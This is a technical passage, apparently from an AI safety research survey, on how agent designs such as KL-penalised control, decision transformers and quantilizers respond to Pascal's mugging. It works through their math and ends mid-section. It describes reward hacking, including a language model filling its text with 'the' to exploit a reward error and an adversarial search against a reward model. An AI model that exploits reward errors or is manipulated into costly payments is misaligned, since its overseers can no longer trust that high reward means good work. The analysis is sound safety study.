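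In the standard offer, each plan makes some outcomes impossible, which would make both divergences infinite. To keep them finite, suppose every outcome has a background probability of $10^{-20}$ under either plan. With a temperature of 1 and an even default, a promise of only about 1.5 units makes the agent as likely to pay as to refuse. Paying raises the jackpot's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-12}$, which the agent counts as an improvement of $\ln(10^8)$, or 18.4 nats, even though the jackpot remains almost impossible.

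The promise's effect also cannot exceed that figure, however large the payoff, but that is enough to make an agent with a default of $10^{-6}$ pay 99% of the time. Threats fail even when the agent thinks there is a 50% chance they are real, because $C$ gives the threatened outcome almost no weight. So reversing the divergence brings back the weaknesses of exact conditioning, and the mugger needs less to exploit them.

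### Does active inference include expected utility?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes active inference as a framework that "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Sajid and colleagues argue for this by removing terms from expected free energy. Removing preferences leaves only information gain, which is the aim of optimal experimental design, and removing information gain leaves expected log-preference, which they identify with expected utility.

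They then simulated all three kinds of agent in the maze for 50 trials. The active inference agent went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The agent that sought only information went to the cue but never went on to the cheese. The expected-utility agent was indifferent between going to the cue and waiting in the middle, and often guessed.

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, objects that a proper maximizer would also visit the cue. Guessing is worth 0 on average because +1 and −1 are equally likely, while checking the cue first is worth 1. The objection seems right, because the simulated agents chose among ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left arm", and none of these has a higher average utility than standing still. A maximizer that plans to go wherever the cue points has an expected utility of 5.76 on Sajid and colleagues' numbers, so it would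 visit the cue without a bonus for curiosity.

Fixed sequences of actions also cause trouble for active inference. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, which accounts for how the agent will choose later, is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps. In both proofs, the reward term grows until it outweighs the entropy term. A mugger can produce the same effect at a fixed temperature by raising $L$.

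Kuhn's other objection concerns the shape of utility. A paraglider can try for a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40% chance, and failure gives 0. Both choices have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and equally uncertain outcomes, so an active inference agent with height as its reward is indifferent. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility rises more slowly than height will choose the safer mountain. An active inference agent could make the same choice if that utility were put into $C$, but Kuhn doubts that proponents of active inference can accept a different utility function for each agent, because they want to derive behaviour from physics.

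Kuhn also shows that an expected-utility agent with an information-theoretic limit on its deliberation behaves exactly like an active inference agent when it can observe the state of the world. When it can't, their objectives differ by an entropy term. With finitely many outcomes, that term is bounded, so it doesn't change how the agent responds to a mugging with large enough stakes.

The shape of utility matters much more. Kuhn's appendix describes the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, and so on, for an infinite expected payout. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of the payout gets an expected utility of only $2\ln 2$ from the game, the same as from a certain 4 dollars. If $u=\ln x$ and the temperature is 1, $C$ has to be proportional to $x$. The sum of 2, 4, 8 and so on is infinite, so $C$ can't be normalized, and changing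 the temperature doesn't help. This gambler maximizes expected utility but has no preference distribution over the game's payouts, so active inference does not include expected utility in general. It does if the list of outcomes is finite and the designer may choose any utility function.

### Planning as ordinary inference

In most active inference models, the agent calculates expected free energy separately and then feeds it into the choice of plan. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show how to get the same result from a single inference. They add a preference prior to the generative model, along with "epistemic priors" that favour informative plans. Minimising the model's variational free energy then gives each plan $\pi$ a probability proportional to

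$$\pi_0(\pi)\,\exp\big(-G(\pi)-B(\pi)\big),$$

where $\pi_0(\pi)$ is the plan's default probability. The complexity term $B$ measures how far the agent's predictions under that plan depart from those of its generative model.

If the predictions match the model, $B$ is zero and the mugger needs about $10^{12}$ units, as before. But inference can also change the predictions. When outcomes are fully visible, $G+B$ is the divergence of the predictions from the preferences plus their divergence from the model. The predictions that minimise this sum are proportional to the square root of the product of preference and model probability, which is a compromise between the two.

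With an even default, the agent then becomes as likely to pay as to refuse when the promise reaches about 27 units, close to the 28 units under exact conditioning. When threatened, it pays 27% of the time, whatever the size of the threat. De Vries and colleagues present $B$ as a way to account for limited computing resources, but it protects the agent from this optimism only if something else keeps the predictions consistent with the model.

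## Goals given as patterns of action

An active inference agent still ranks outcomes, so a mugger can try to describe an outcome extreme enough to change its plan. Some goals don't rank outcomes. An agent with this kind of goal has a model of how to act and does what the model predicts. For example, an apprentice copying a master potter may know how to act without having an opinion about how good every possible world would be.

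### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, who also proposed reading log-preferences as utilities, develops this idea in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The concept comes from predictive processing, a theory of the mind in which a belief and a goal are both models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do.

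Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function assigns a number to any state of the world, so it usually depends on simple features that exist in almost every possible world, such as people's welfare. By contrast, someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed ideal of how its parts fit together. They may not be able to score cathedrals far from that ideal, or say whether a 20% chance of one cathedral beats a 30% chance of another. A rocket fixed on a target similarly checks and corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

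*On Goal-Models* does not discuss Pascal's mugging, and Ngo calls the idea of goal-models "fairly inchoate". But the mugger's argument depends on weighing a low probability against a large payoff, and a pure goal-model has no rule for doing that.

Ngo also points out that steering stops working when the goal is too far away. A high school student who wants to run a major company, for example, first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. That choice involves comparing probabilities, so a mugger can try to influence it.

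### The payoff as part of the context

The simplest agent of this kind is a pure imitator. It pays with probability

$$\pi(\text{pay})=M(\text{pay}\mid\text{everything the agent has heard}),$$

where $M$ is its model of how someone would act. In KL-penalised control, the agent multiplied $L$ by its credence and put the result in an exponent. The imitator does no such calculation, and $L$ reaches it only as a number in the mugger's story. Taking the logarithm of $M$ as a utility would not change this, because it would give a utility to each action and none to the payoff.

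The story can still change what the model predicts. If the people the model learned from refuse such offers 999 times in 1,000, whatever the sum $L$, the agent pays 0.1% of the time. If the model learned from expected-utility maximizers with a credence of $10^{-12}$, the agent starts paying when $L$ passes $10^{12}$, as they do. A model that had learned only from Bostrom's dialogue would predict that Pascal hands over the wallet. Language models' training data contains people of all these kinds, so how the models respond to such offers is an empirical question.

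An imitator can pass all four tests if the person it copies would. A sensible person refuses a stranger with a fantastic story but pays 1 unit for a well-supported chance at a million, so a good copy passes the promise, threat and evidence tests. But the copy also inherits the person's rare mistakes, which can be enough to fail the loss test. Imitation does not explain how the sensible person resists the mugger.

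### Choosing between goal-models

People have more than one pattern of action to draw on, and a claim can be evidence about which one fits the situation. Suppose an agent has two goal-models. The "careful stranger" pays with probability $10^{-6}$, and the "rescuer" pays with probability 0.9 on hearing that lives are at stake. The agent starts with 99% of its weight on the careful stranger and 1% on the rescuer. If the mugger's words don't change these weights, it pays with probability

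$$0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times0.9\approx0.9\%.$$

Now suppose that pleas like the mugger's are 100 times as common in real emergencies as in other encounters. By Bayes' rule, the rescuer's weight rises from 1% to about 50%, and the agent pays 45% of the time. If the ratio is 10,000, the rescuer's weight is 99% and the agent pays 89% of the time.

The probability of paying can't exceed 90%, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, but a limit that high gives little protection. To keep the probability below 1%, the designer has to make sure that every model gives paying a probability below 1% in response to the mugger's story.

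A larger $L$ helps the mugger only if it makes the plea more typical of emergencies. It may well make the plea less typical, since real emergencies don't involve 3↑↑↑↑3 people. But an agent that had learned to act as a rescuer more readily when more lives were at stake might extend that pattern to absurd numbers, and Bayes' rule would not prevent this. Ngo suggests that people choose their goals partly to maintain identities such as "I'm a good person". A mugger who insists that any good person would pay is appealing to that motive.

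How the agent combines its models also matters. Ngo mentions a formalism that merges disagreeing models by minimising their inconsistency, though he distrusts any global measure of it. One such measure is the sum of the KL divergences from the merged policy to each model. With equal weights, minimising this sum sets the merged odds of paying to the square root of the product of the two models' odds. This gives $\sqrt{10^{-6}\times9}=0.003$, so the agent pays 0.3% of the time, compared with 45% under a plain average of the probabilities. A very low probability of paying in one model can therefore keep the merged probability low even when the other model's is high.

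### Treating its own payment as evidence

Imitation has another weakness when the people in the data knew something that the agent doesn't. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate it with an expert trader who always profits because he can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. A model given only the trades and the profits can't tell when to buy, so it buys or sells at random. It then predicts a profit because every trade in its data made one. The paper calls this mistake of treating one's own action as evidence "auto-suggestive delusions", a term from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues.

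A mugger could benefit from the same mistake. Suppose people in the data rarely paid strangers with fantastic stories, and 99% of those who did had seen private proof. The imitator almost never pays, but if it does pay once, it infers from its own payment that there was probably proof. When the mugger comes back for more, the agent acts like someone who has checked the story. So a low probability of paying the first time doesn't guarantee a low total loss.

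Douglas and colleagues tested for this delusion with a padlock that had 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game and five were random, and the experts in the training data always knew the full code. The trained model could learn only the ten fixed settings, but it expected the lock to open after its first attempt. The KL divergence between its predictions and the truth was 1.39 nats. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures labelled as such, cut the divergence to 0.18 nats, and the model still found the code about as often as before.

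### Conditioning on a target return

A commenter on Ngo's essay suggests decision transformers as a "great toy model" of these ideas. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the kind of neural network behind language models on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording included the total reward from that point to the end. To use the network, the designer enters a target return, and the network predicts the next action in a recording with that return. After each step, the designer lowers the target by the reward received. The method averaged 74.7 on a set of simulated robot tasks where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading conventional method.

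The commenter notes that such an agent has no utility function and may not be able to report how likely it is to reach its goal. It can also confuse causes with correlations and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to produce the outcome it is conditioned on.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that this training approaches with unlimited data:

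$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\frac{P(\text{target}\mid a)}{P(\text{target})}.$$

This uses Bayes' rule as in exact conditioning, with the target return in place of the optimality variable. The default policy $\pi_0$ is the behaviour in the recordings.

We can apply this to the standard offer by counting any return at or above the target as success and assuming the promised payoff is large enough to reach it. If the agent refuses, it reaches the target 30% of the time. If it pays, the mugger's promise adds $0.7\times10^{-12}$ to that chance, which raises the odds of paying by about two parts in a trillion. Increasing $L$ further has no effect. If losing 1 unit lowers the chance of reaching the target from 30% to 29%, an agent with an even default pays 49% of the time.

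If only the mugger's payoff could reach the target, however, refusing has no chance of success, so the formula gives it a probability of zero. The agent pays with certainty, whether its credence is $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-100}$ and however rarely it pays by default, as long as both probabilities are above zero. The table shows the cases in between, ignoring the effect of the 1-unit cost.

| Chance of the target after refusing | Pays, even default | Pays, default $10^{-6}$ |
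|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 50% | 0.0001% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 67% | 0.0002% |
| $10^{-15}$ | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| $10^{-18}$ | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Threats have almost no effect on this agent. If a threat is genuine, refusing can at most reduce the agent's chance of reaching the target to zero, and the agent puts the probability that the threat is genuine at only one in a trillion.

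### A fixed target as a bounded utility

A target acts as a bounded utility function because it values every success at 1 and every failure at 0. An agent with a modest target therefore resists both promises and threats of any size. A maximizer with the same utility function would pay whenever paying raised the chance of success at all, but the conditioning agent stays near its default if paying makes only a small difference to that chance.

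A modest target also limits how much good evidence can change the agent's behavior. In the evidence test, when the agent has a credence of 1/2 in a promise large enough to reach the target, paying raises the chance of success from 30% to 65%. An agent whose default probability of paying is 1/2 then pays 68% of the time, but an agent whose default is $10^{-6}$ pays about twice in a million offers.

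A more ambitious target can fix this. Suppose the target is a million units, and the agent reaches it without the mugger once in a billion times. If the agent's default probability of paying is $10^{-6}$, it pays 99.8% of the time when its credence in the mugger's claim is 1/2, but only about once in a million times when its credence is $10^{-12}$. It passes the promise and threat tests, and the promise form of the evidence test.

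But the size of a failure no longer affects the agent's choice. Suppose the mugger asks it to cause $10^{12}$ units of damage, and the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to a promise that, if kept, would leave it a million units ahead. The agent agrees 99.8% of the time, whereas an ordinary maximizer would refuse because the expected result is a loss of about $5\times10^{11}$ units. A designer could prevent this by adding a target for damage. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the conditioning formula for several returns at once, so the designer could ask for both a chosen reward and zero damage. An action certain to cause damage would then have a probability of zero.

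Russo describes a method that preserves the size of the reward. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then counts each recording as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. If the scale in the standard offer runs from losing 1 unit to winning the jackpot, refusing has a success probability of $1/L$ and paying has a success probability of $p$, so the odds of paying are the default odds multiplied by $pL$. An agent with an even default is equally likely to pay or refuse when the jackpot is $10^{12}$, and an agent with a default of $10^{-6}$ when it is $10^{18}$. KL-penalised control with the same low default required a jackpot of only $1.5\times10^{13}$. The default is much more effective here because the odds grow in proportion to $L$, whereas under KL-penalised control they grow exponentially. The agent still fails the promise test unless the designer fixes the top of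 the scale before the mugger speaks.

### Targets that drift out of reach

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that designers generally set a decision transformer's first target return above the theoretical maximum, to push the model towards better actions. The paper adds that targets much too high or too low make performance worse.

A reasonable target can become impossible during a task, because the designer subtracts rewards from it as they arrive and a run of bad luck leaves more to earn. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of a Pong match that ends at 20 points. A player who has already lost 19 points would have to win the next 20 in a row to earn a return of 20 from there. That is almost impossible, so the recordings contain no example of a return-to-go of 20 from that position. The conditioning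 formula then divides zero by zero, and the data no longer determine what the network will do.

An ideal version of the agent is easiest to mug when none of its available actions can reach the target. If a mugger then offers an action that reaches it with probability $10^{-12}$, the agent takes that action every time, because it is the only one that can succeed. A decision transformer conditions on one particular return, so the mugger also has to promise an amount that produces that return. Promising too much would fail, but a mugger who knew the target could easily adjust the offer.

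### Counting on luck

Experiments on these agents involve probabilities much larger than $10^{-12}$, but the agents show the same preference for lucky outcomes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. The recordings contain all three actions equally often. A third of the games that ended with a reward of 1 involved the second action, so an agent conditioned on a reward of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data can't help, because the agent has learned the conditional probabilities correctly.

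A decision transformer's best average in this game was −0.02, while a conventional value-based method earned the maximum of 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where chance decides which tiles appear, the decision transformer scored 0.57 out of 1 and the conventional method scored 0.70. Twenty times as much data made no difference to the decision transformer's performance.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an even closer parallel to the mugging. A safe action always gives $1-\epsilon$, and a gamble gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles, because the safe action never gives exactly 1. With $\epsilon=10^{-12}$, it gives up a nearly perfect reward for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a slightly better one. Lowering the target to $1-\epsilon$ solves the problem in this case.

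Their main theorem explains why the target matters so much. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the default policy achieves the target, $\epsilon$ the largest probability that the world departs from its usual response to an action, and $H$ the number of steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent lowers its target as rewards arrive, its expected return falls short of the target by at most

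$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Suppose the mugger's honesty is the only uncertainty, so $\epsilon=10^{-12}$, and the default is equally likely to pay or refuse. If the target is the return from refusing, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the shortfall is at most $4\times10^{-12}$. If the target is the jackpot, $\alpha$ is $5\times10^{-13}$ and the bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

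A high target can be useful up to a point. In one of Russo's examples, an agent chooses among 100 options. One reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. With a target of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so conditioning on success improves the agent's choices. With a target of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%, so conditioning favours the volatile options and the agent does worse than if it had chosen at random.

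Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way reliably achieves a target exactly when conditioning on that target leaves the world's probabilities unchanged. A jackpot from the mugger violates this condition, because conditioning on it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from $10^{-12}$ to 1. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did and carry no information about its luck, then conditions on each group's average return. The ESPER agent earned the full 1.0 in the gambling game and 0.81 in 2048.

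Conditioning on average returns brings expected value back into the decision. If the agent applied ESPER's rule to its own beliefs about the standard offer, paying would have an average return of $pL-1$. It would then pay a mugger who promised $10^{14}$ if its target were 99 and no other action could reach that target, but it would refuse the same offer if its target were 0, because refusing has an average return of exactly 0. The agent no longer treats a one-in-a-trillion chance as a certainty, but its resistance to large promises still comes from the fixed target.

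### Planning for a less capable self

Conditioned agents make some mistakes that don't involve luck. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a race with two trails that each fork halfway. On the ridge trail, one branch always succeeds and the other ends in a chasm. On the forest trail, both branches succeed with probability 3/4. The best plan is to take the ridge trail and then the branch that always succeeds.

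If the default policy picks every branch at random, the ridge leads to success half the time and the forest three quarters of the time. An agent conditioned on success therefore takes the ridge with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+3/4}=40\%.$$

But if the agent did take the ridge, conditioning on success at the fork would make it choose the right branch every time. It avoids the ridge because it assumes its later choices will follow the default policy, which they won't. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence, and measure it by the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the policy it would choose if it correctly predicted its own future behaviour.

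Incoherence gives some accidental protection against a mugger whose scheme takes many steps. If the payoff requires ten successive payments and the agent pays half the time by default, then after the first payment it expects a 1 in 512 chance of completing the scheme. The promise therefore adds about $2\times10^{-15}$ to the chance of success, compared with $10^{-12}$ if one payment were enough. This protection disappears if the mugger offers the only route to the target, because any positive chance is then enough.

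Developers can remove incoherence by retraining the agent on its own actions and conditioning on success again. In the mountain race, the probability of taking the ridge rises from 40% to 47% after the second round of conditioning, and to 90% after the tenth. Karwowski and Douglas prove that no round lowers the agent's return. The policies also approach an optimal one, provided the original default gave every action some chance. If each action has a predictable result, repeated retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

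Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on small decision problems. In the earlier paper, Douglas and colleagues trained a decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and conditioned it on winning. It scored 0.71 when playing first against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. Two rounds of retraining raised the score to 0.83.

Retraining also gradually removes the influence of the default policy. After $n$ rounds with a single decision, the agent's odds of paying are its default odds multiplied by the $n$th power of the ratio of its chance of success if it pays to its chance if it refuses. If paying lowers the chance of reaching the target from 30% to 29%, an agent that started with an even default pays about 3% of the time after 100 rounds. If paying raises the chance at all, enough retraining makes the agent pay almost every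 time. With a gain of $0.7\times10^{-12}$, the agent would need about 300 billion rounds to pay twice as often as it refuses. In the limit, the agent maximizes its chance of reaching the target, which makes it an expected-utility maximizer with a bounded utility function.

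## Hard limits on departure from a default policy

Under KL-penalised control, a large enough payoff outweighs the penalty for departing from the default policy. A designer can instead set a fixed limit on how far the agent can depart from that policy. The agent's probability of paying the mugger then has an upper bound that depends on the limit and the default policy, but not on $L$.

### A budget of KL divergence

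An agent with a KL budget maximises expected utility over the policies that satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the budget in nats. To find the most it can pay, divide its actions into paying and everything else. Merging actions never increases the KL divergence, so if the default probability of paying is $x_0$ and the new probability is $x$, then

$$x\ln\frac{x}{x_0}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-x_0}\le\kappa.$$

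The left side rises as $x$ moves above $x_0$, so $x$ has a largest permitted value. With a budget of 0.1 nats and a default probability of paying of $10^{-6}$, the agent can pay at most about 1.2% of the time, whatever the mugger offers. Paying 1.19% of the time uses 0.0998 nats, and paying 1.20% of the time uses 0.1008.

The agent uses its whole budget as soon as paying looks worthwhile. It never pays while $L$ is below $10^{12}$, and it pays 1.2% of the time at any higher value. It responds to threats in the same way. The agent passes the promise and threat tests, but a large budget would give little protection.

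| Budget in nats | Most the agent pays, default $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

With an even default, 0.1 nats lets the agent pay 72% of the time.

A budget acts like a KL penalty whose temperature rises with the stakes. Holding the agent at 1.2% requires a temperature of about $(pL-1)/9.4$, which is 10.5 when $L=10^{14}$ and over 10 million when $L=10^{20}$.

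Making payment rarer under the default policy lowers the ceiling surprisingly little. If the default probability of paying falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$, an agent with a KL budget of 0.1 nats can still pay 0.47% of the time. KL divergence is an average over the actions the agent takes, so an action it takes 1% of the time contributes only 1% of its log-ratio. The agent can therefore make one rare action thousands of times more likely and stay within a small budget.

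### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter design, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ of its default policy. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests a default that weights actions by how likely a person would be to take them. The agent would then behave like a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

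To build the policy $Q$, go down the ranking from the best action until the default probabilities add up to $q$. Each action above the cut-off gets probability $\pi_0(a)/q$. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and every action below it gets zero. Since only part of the cut-off action's default probability may fit inside the top fraction, it cannot get more than $\pi_0(a)/q$ either. For every action, then,

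$$Q(a)\le\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ therefore causes, on average, at most 100 times as much harm as its default policy. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harms are. Taylor also proved that no policy under the same cap can achieve a higher expected utility, since the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before giving any to others.

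In the standard offer with a default of $10^{-6}$, this quantilizer pays once in 10,000 offers when $L$ exceeds $10^{12}$. Its KL divergence from the default cannot exceed $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats, but an agent with only a KL limit of 4.6 nats could pay 38% of the time. The quantilizer is much stricter because its limit applies to each action separately.

The cap protects the agent only if the default policy's probability of paying is below $q$. If the default is equally likely to pay or refuse, paying fills the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer pays every time.

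Language-model developers often use a similar method called best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives its density as $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is a response's reward percentile under the default. This density never exceeds $n$, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the default, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer at $q=1/n$. With $n=100$, an agent choosing its reply to the mugger this way would again pay about once in 10,000 offers.

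As $n$ grows, the selected responses become less typical and their reward estimates less reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of atypical responses. This lowers the agent's estimates for those responses, whereas a quantilizer keeps its estimates and limits how it acts on them.

### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

Critics have objected that a quantilizer is merely a maximizer with less room to choose. They argue that a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose plan has to fit into $n$ bits, give or take a constant. At $q=0.01$, $n$ is about 6.6. The argument has two halves:

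- If the default policy gives every $n$-bit plan a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, the best such plan fills the top $2^{-n}$ by itself, unless even better plans are there. The quantilizer then does at least as well as the maximizer.
- A short pseudo-random program can list plans sampled from the default. A plan in the top $2^{-n}$ will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries, and the maximizer can specify it by its position in the list, using about $n$ bits.

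AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critics saw little value in quantilizers.

The equivalence is about how much utility the agents obtain, not how often they take a particular harmful action. One bit is enough to write "pay" or "refuse", so a maximizer limited to one bit pays every time $L$ exceeds $10^{12}$. The corresponding quantilizer has $q=1/2$, so if the default policy pays with probability $10^{-6}$, the quantilizer pays at most twice in a million offers on average. The first half of the argument also requires a default that makes short plans fairly likely, but a default based on human behaviour can make a short plan extremely unlikely.

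*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more persistent objection: making a quantilizer more capable than the model it samples from makes it more dangerous by as much. Halving $q$ doubles the maximum probability of rare harmful actions as well as rare brilliant ones. The post also objects that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. A straightforward version with $q=0.01$ has to generate about 100 plans for each one it uses.

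### Catastrophic Goodhart

Agents with these ceilings still fail the loss test. If the mugger asks for $10^{12}$ units of damage and promises enough in return, an agent with a 1.2% ceiling does 12 billion units of damage on average, and a quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 ceiling does 100 million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward $U$ that an agent optimises as

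$$U=V+X,$$

where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is an error. The result depends on how often extreme rewards occur under the default policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(U>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0,$$

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential.

For a heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, they prove that some policy has an expected reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. Every reward above the threshold is worth more than $t$, so the change adds at least about $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

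$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and $c=100$. Each policy in this table adds about 150 to the average reward.

| Threshold | Default chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 0.22 |
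| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.01% | 0.0031 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 |

The agent departs from its default policy less and less often, but for larger and larger rewards. If those rewards are errors, true utility stays close to the default policy's. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, which generate text one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text.

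The same construction works with damage in place of reward. If the default policy's damage is heavy-tailed, a policy with very little KL divergence from it can do arbitrarily large expected damage. An agent would not normally seek damage for its own sake, but a mugger can ask the agent to cause it.

Light-tailed rewards behave differently. If the average of $e^{sU}$ under the default is finite for some $s>0$, then any policy within the budget satisfies

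$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\le\frac{\kappa+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sU}]}{s}.$$

If the chance that reward exceeds $x$ under the default policy is $e^{-x}$, raising the average reward by 100 requires a KL divergence of at least 95 nats from that policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility $V$ and the reward's error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then average true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

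The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist within any budget, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a capped KL divergence probably would. They imagine an AI that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how severely it exploits them. Exploiting an error more severely adds reward without using more of the budget, so at high rewards the AI gives up quality before exploitation.

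### Conditioning on a high reward

Besides KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that samples actions from its default policy but keeps only those with a reward of at least $t$. This agent is a quantilizer whose $q$ is the default policy's probability of reaching $t$, so raising $t$ lowers $q$.

Here they assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite average. If $X$ has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the tail of $V$ is lighter by more than a factor of $t$, then

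$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

A very high total almost always comes from one extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of high true utility $V$. A quantilizer with a tiny $q$ would therefore be no more useful on average than its default policy. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a bell curve's is, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average of $V$ grows without limit as $q$ shrinks.

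The light-tailed result can fail if the error depends on the true utility. Suppose $V$ follows a standard bell curve. The error follows a wider bell curve when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest rewards then come from mediocre actions with large errors, and the average of $V$ returns to zero.

In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues took up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest reward. When the errors in the reward followed a bell curve, true utility rose steadily with the number of samples. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and began to fall after 100 to 1,000 samples. With a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never noticeably improved true utility.

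Kwa and colleagues also trained a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence close to a fixed target. The model wrote sensible text at first, but later filled its responses with "the" and reached rewards above a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

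### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama text results are more relevant because a developer would start from a chat model rather than random tokens.

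Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the chat model, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,339.70. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

$$0.01\times(\ln 0.01+1339.70)=13.35\text{ nats}.$$

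The gain in average reward would be $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, or 0.019. The paper prints 0.02571, the result of adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Either gain is tiny for 13.35 nats, which would be enough to restrict the chat model to its best 1.6 responses in a million.

These results suggest that ordinary reward models had light-tailed errors, but the search covered few of the possible sequences. Even light tails may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a reward model eventually reduced true quality, and they suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

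### Chi-squared limits

A chi-squared limit is stricter than a KL budget, because it squares the departure from the default:

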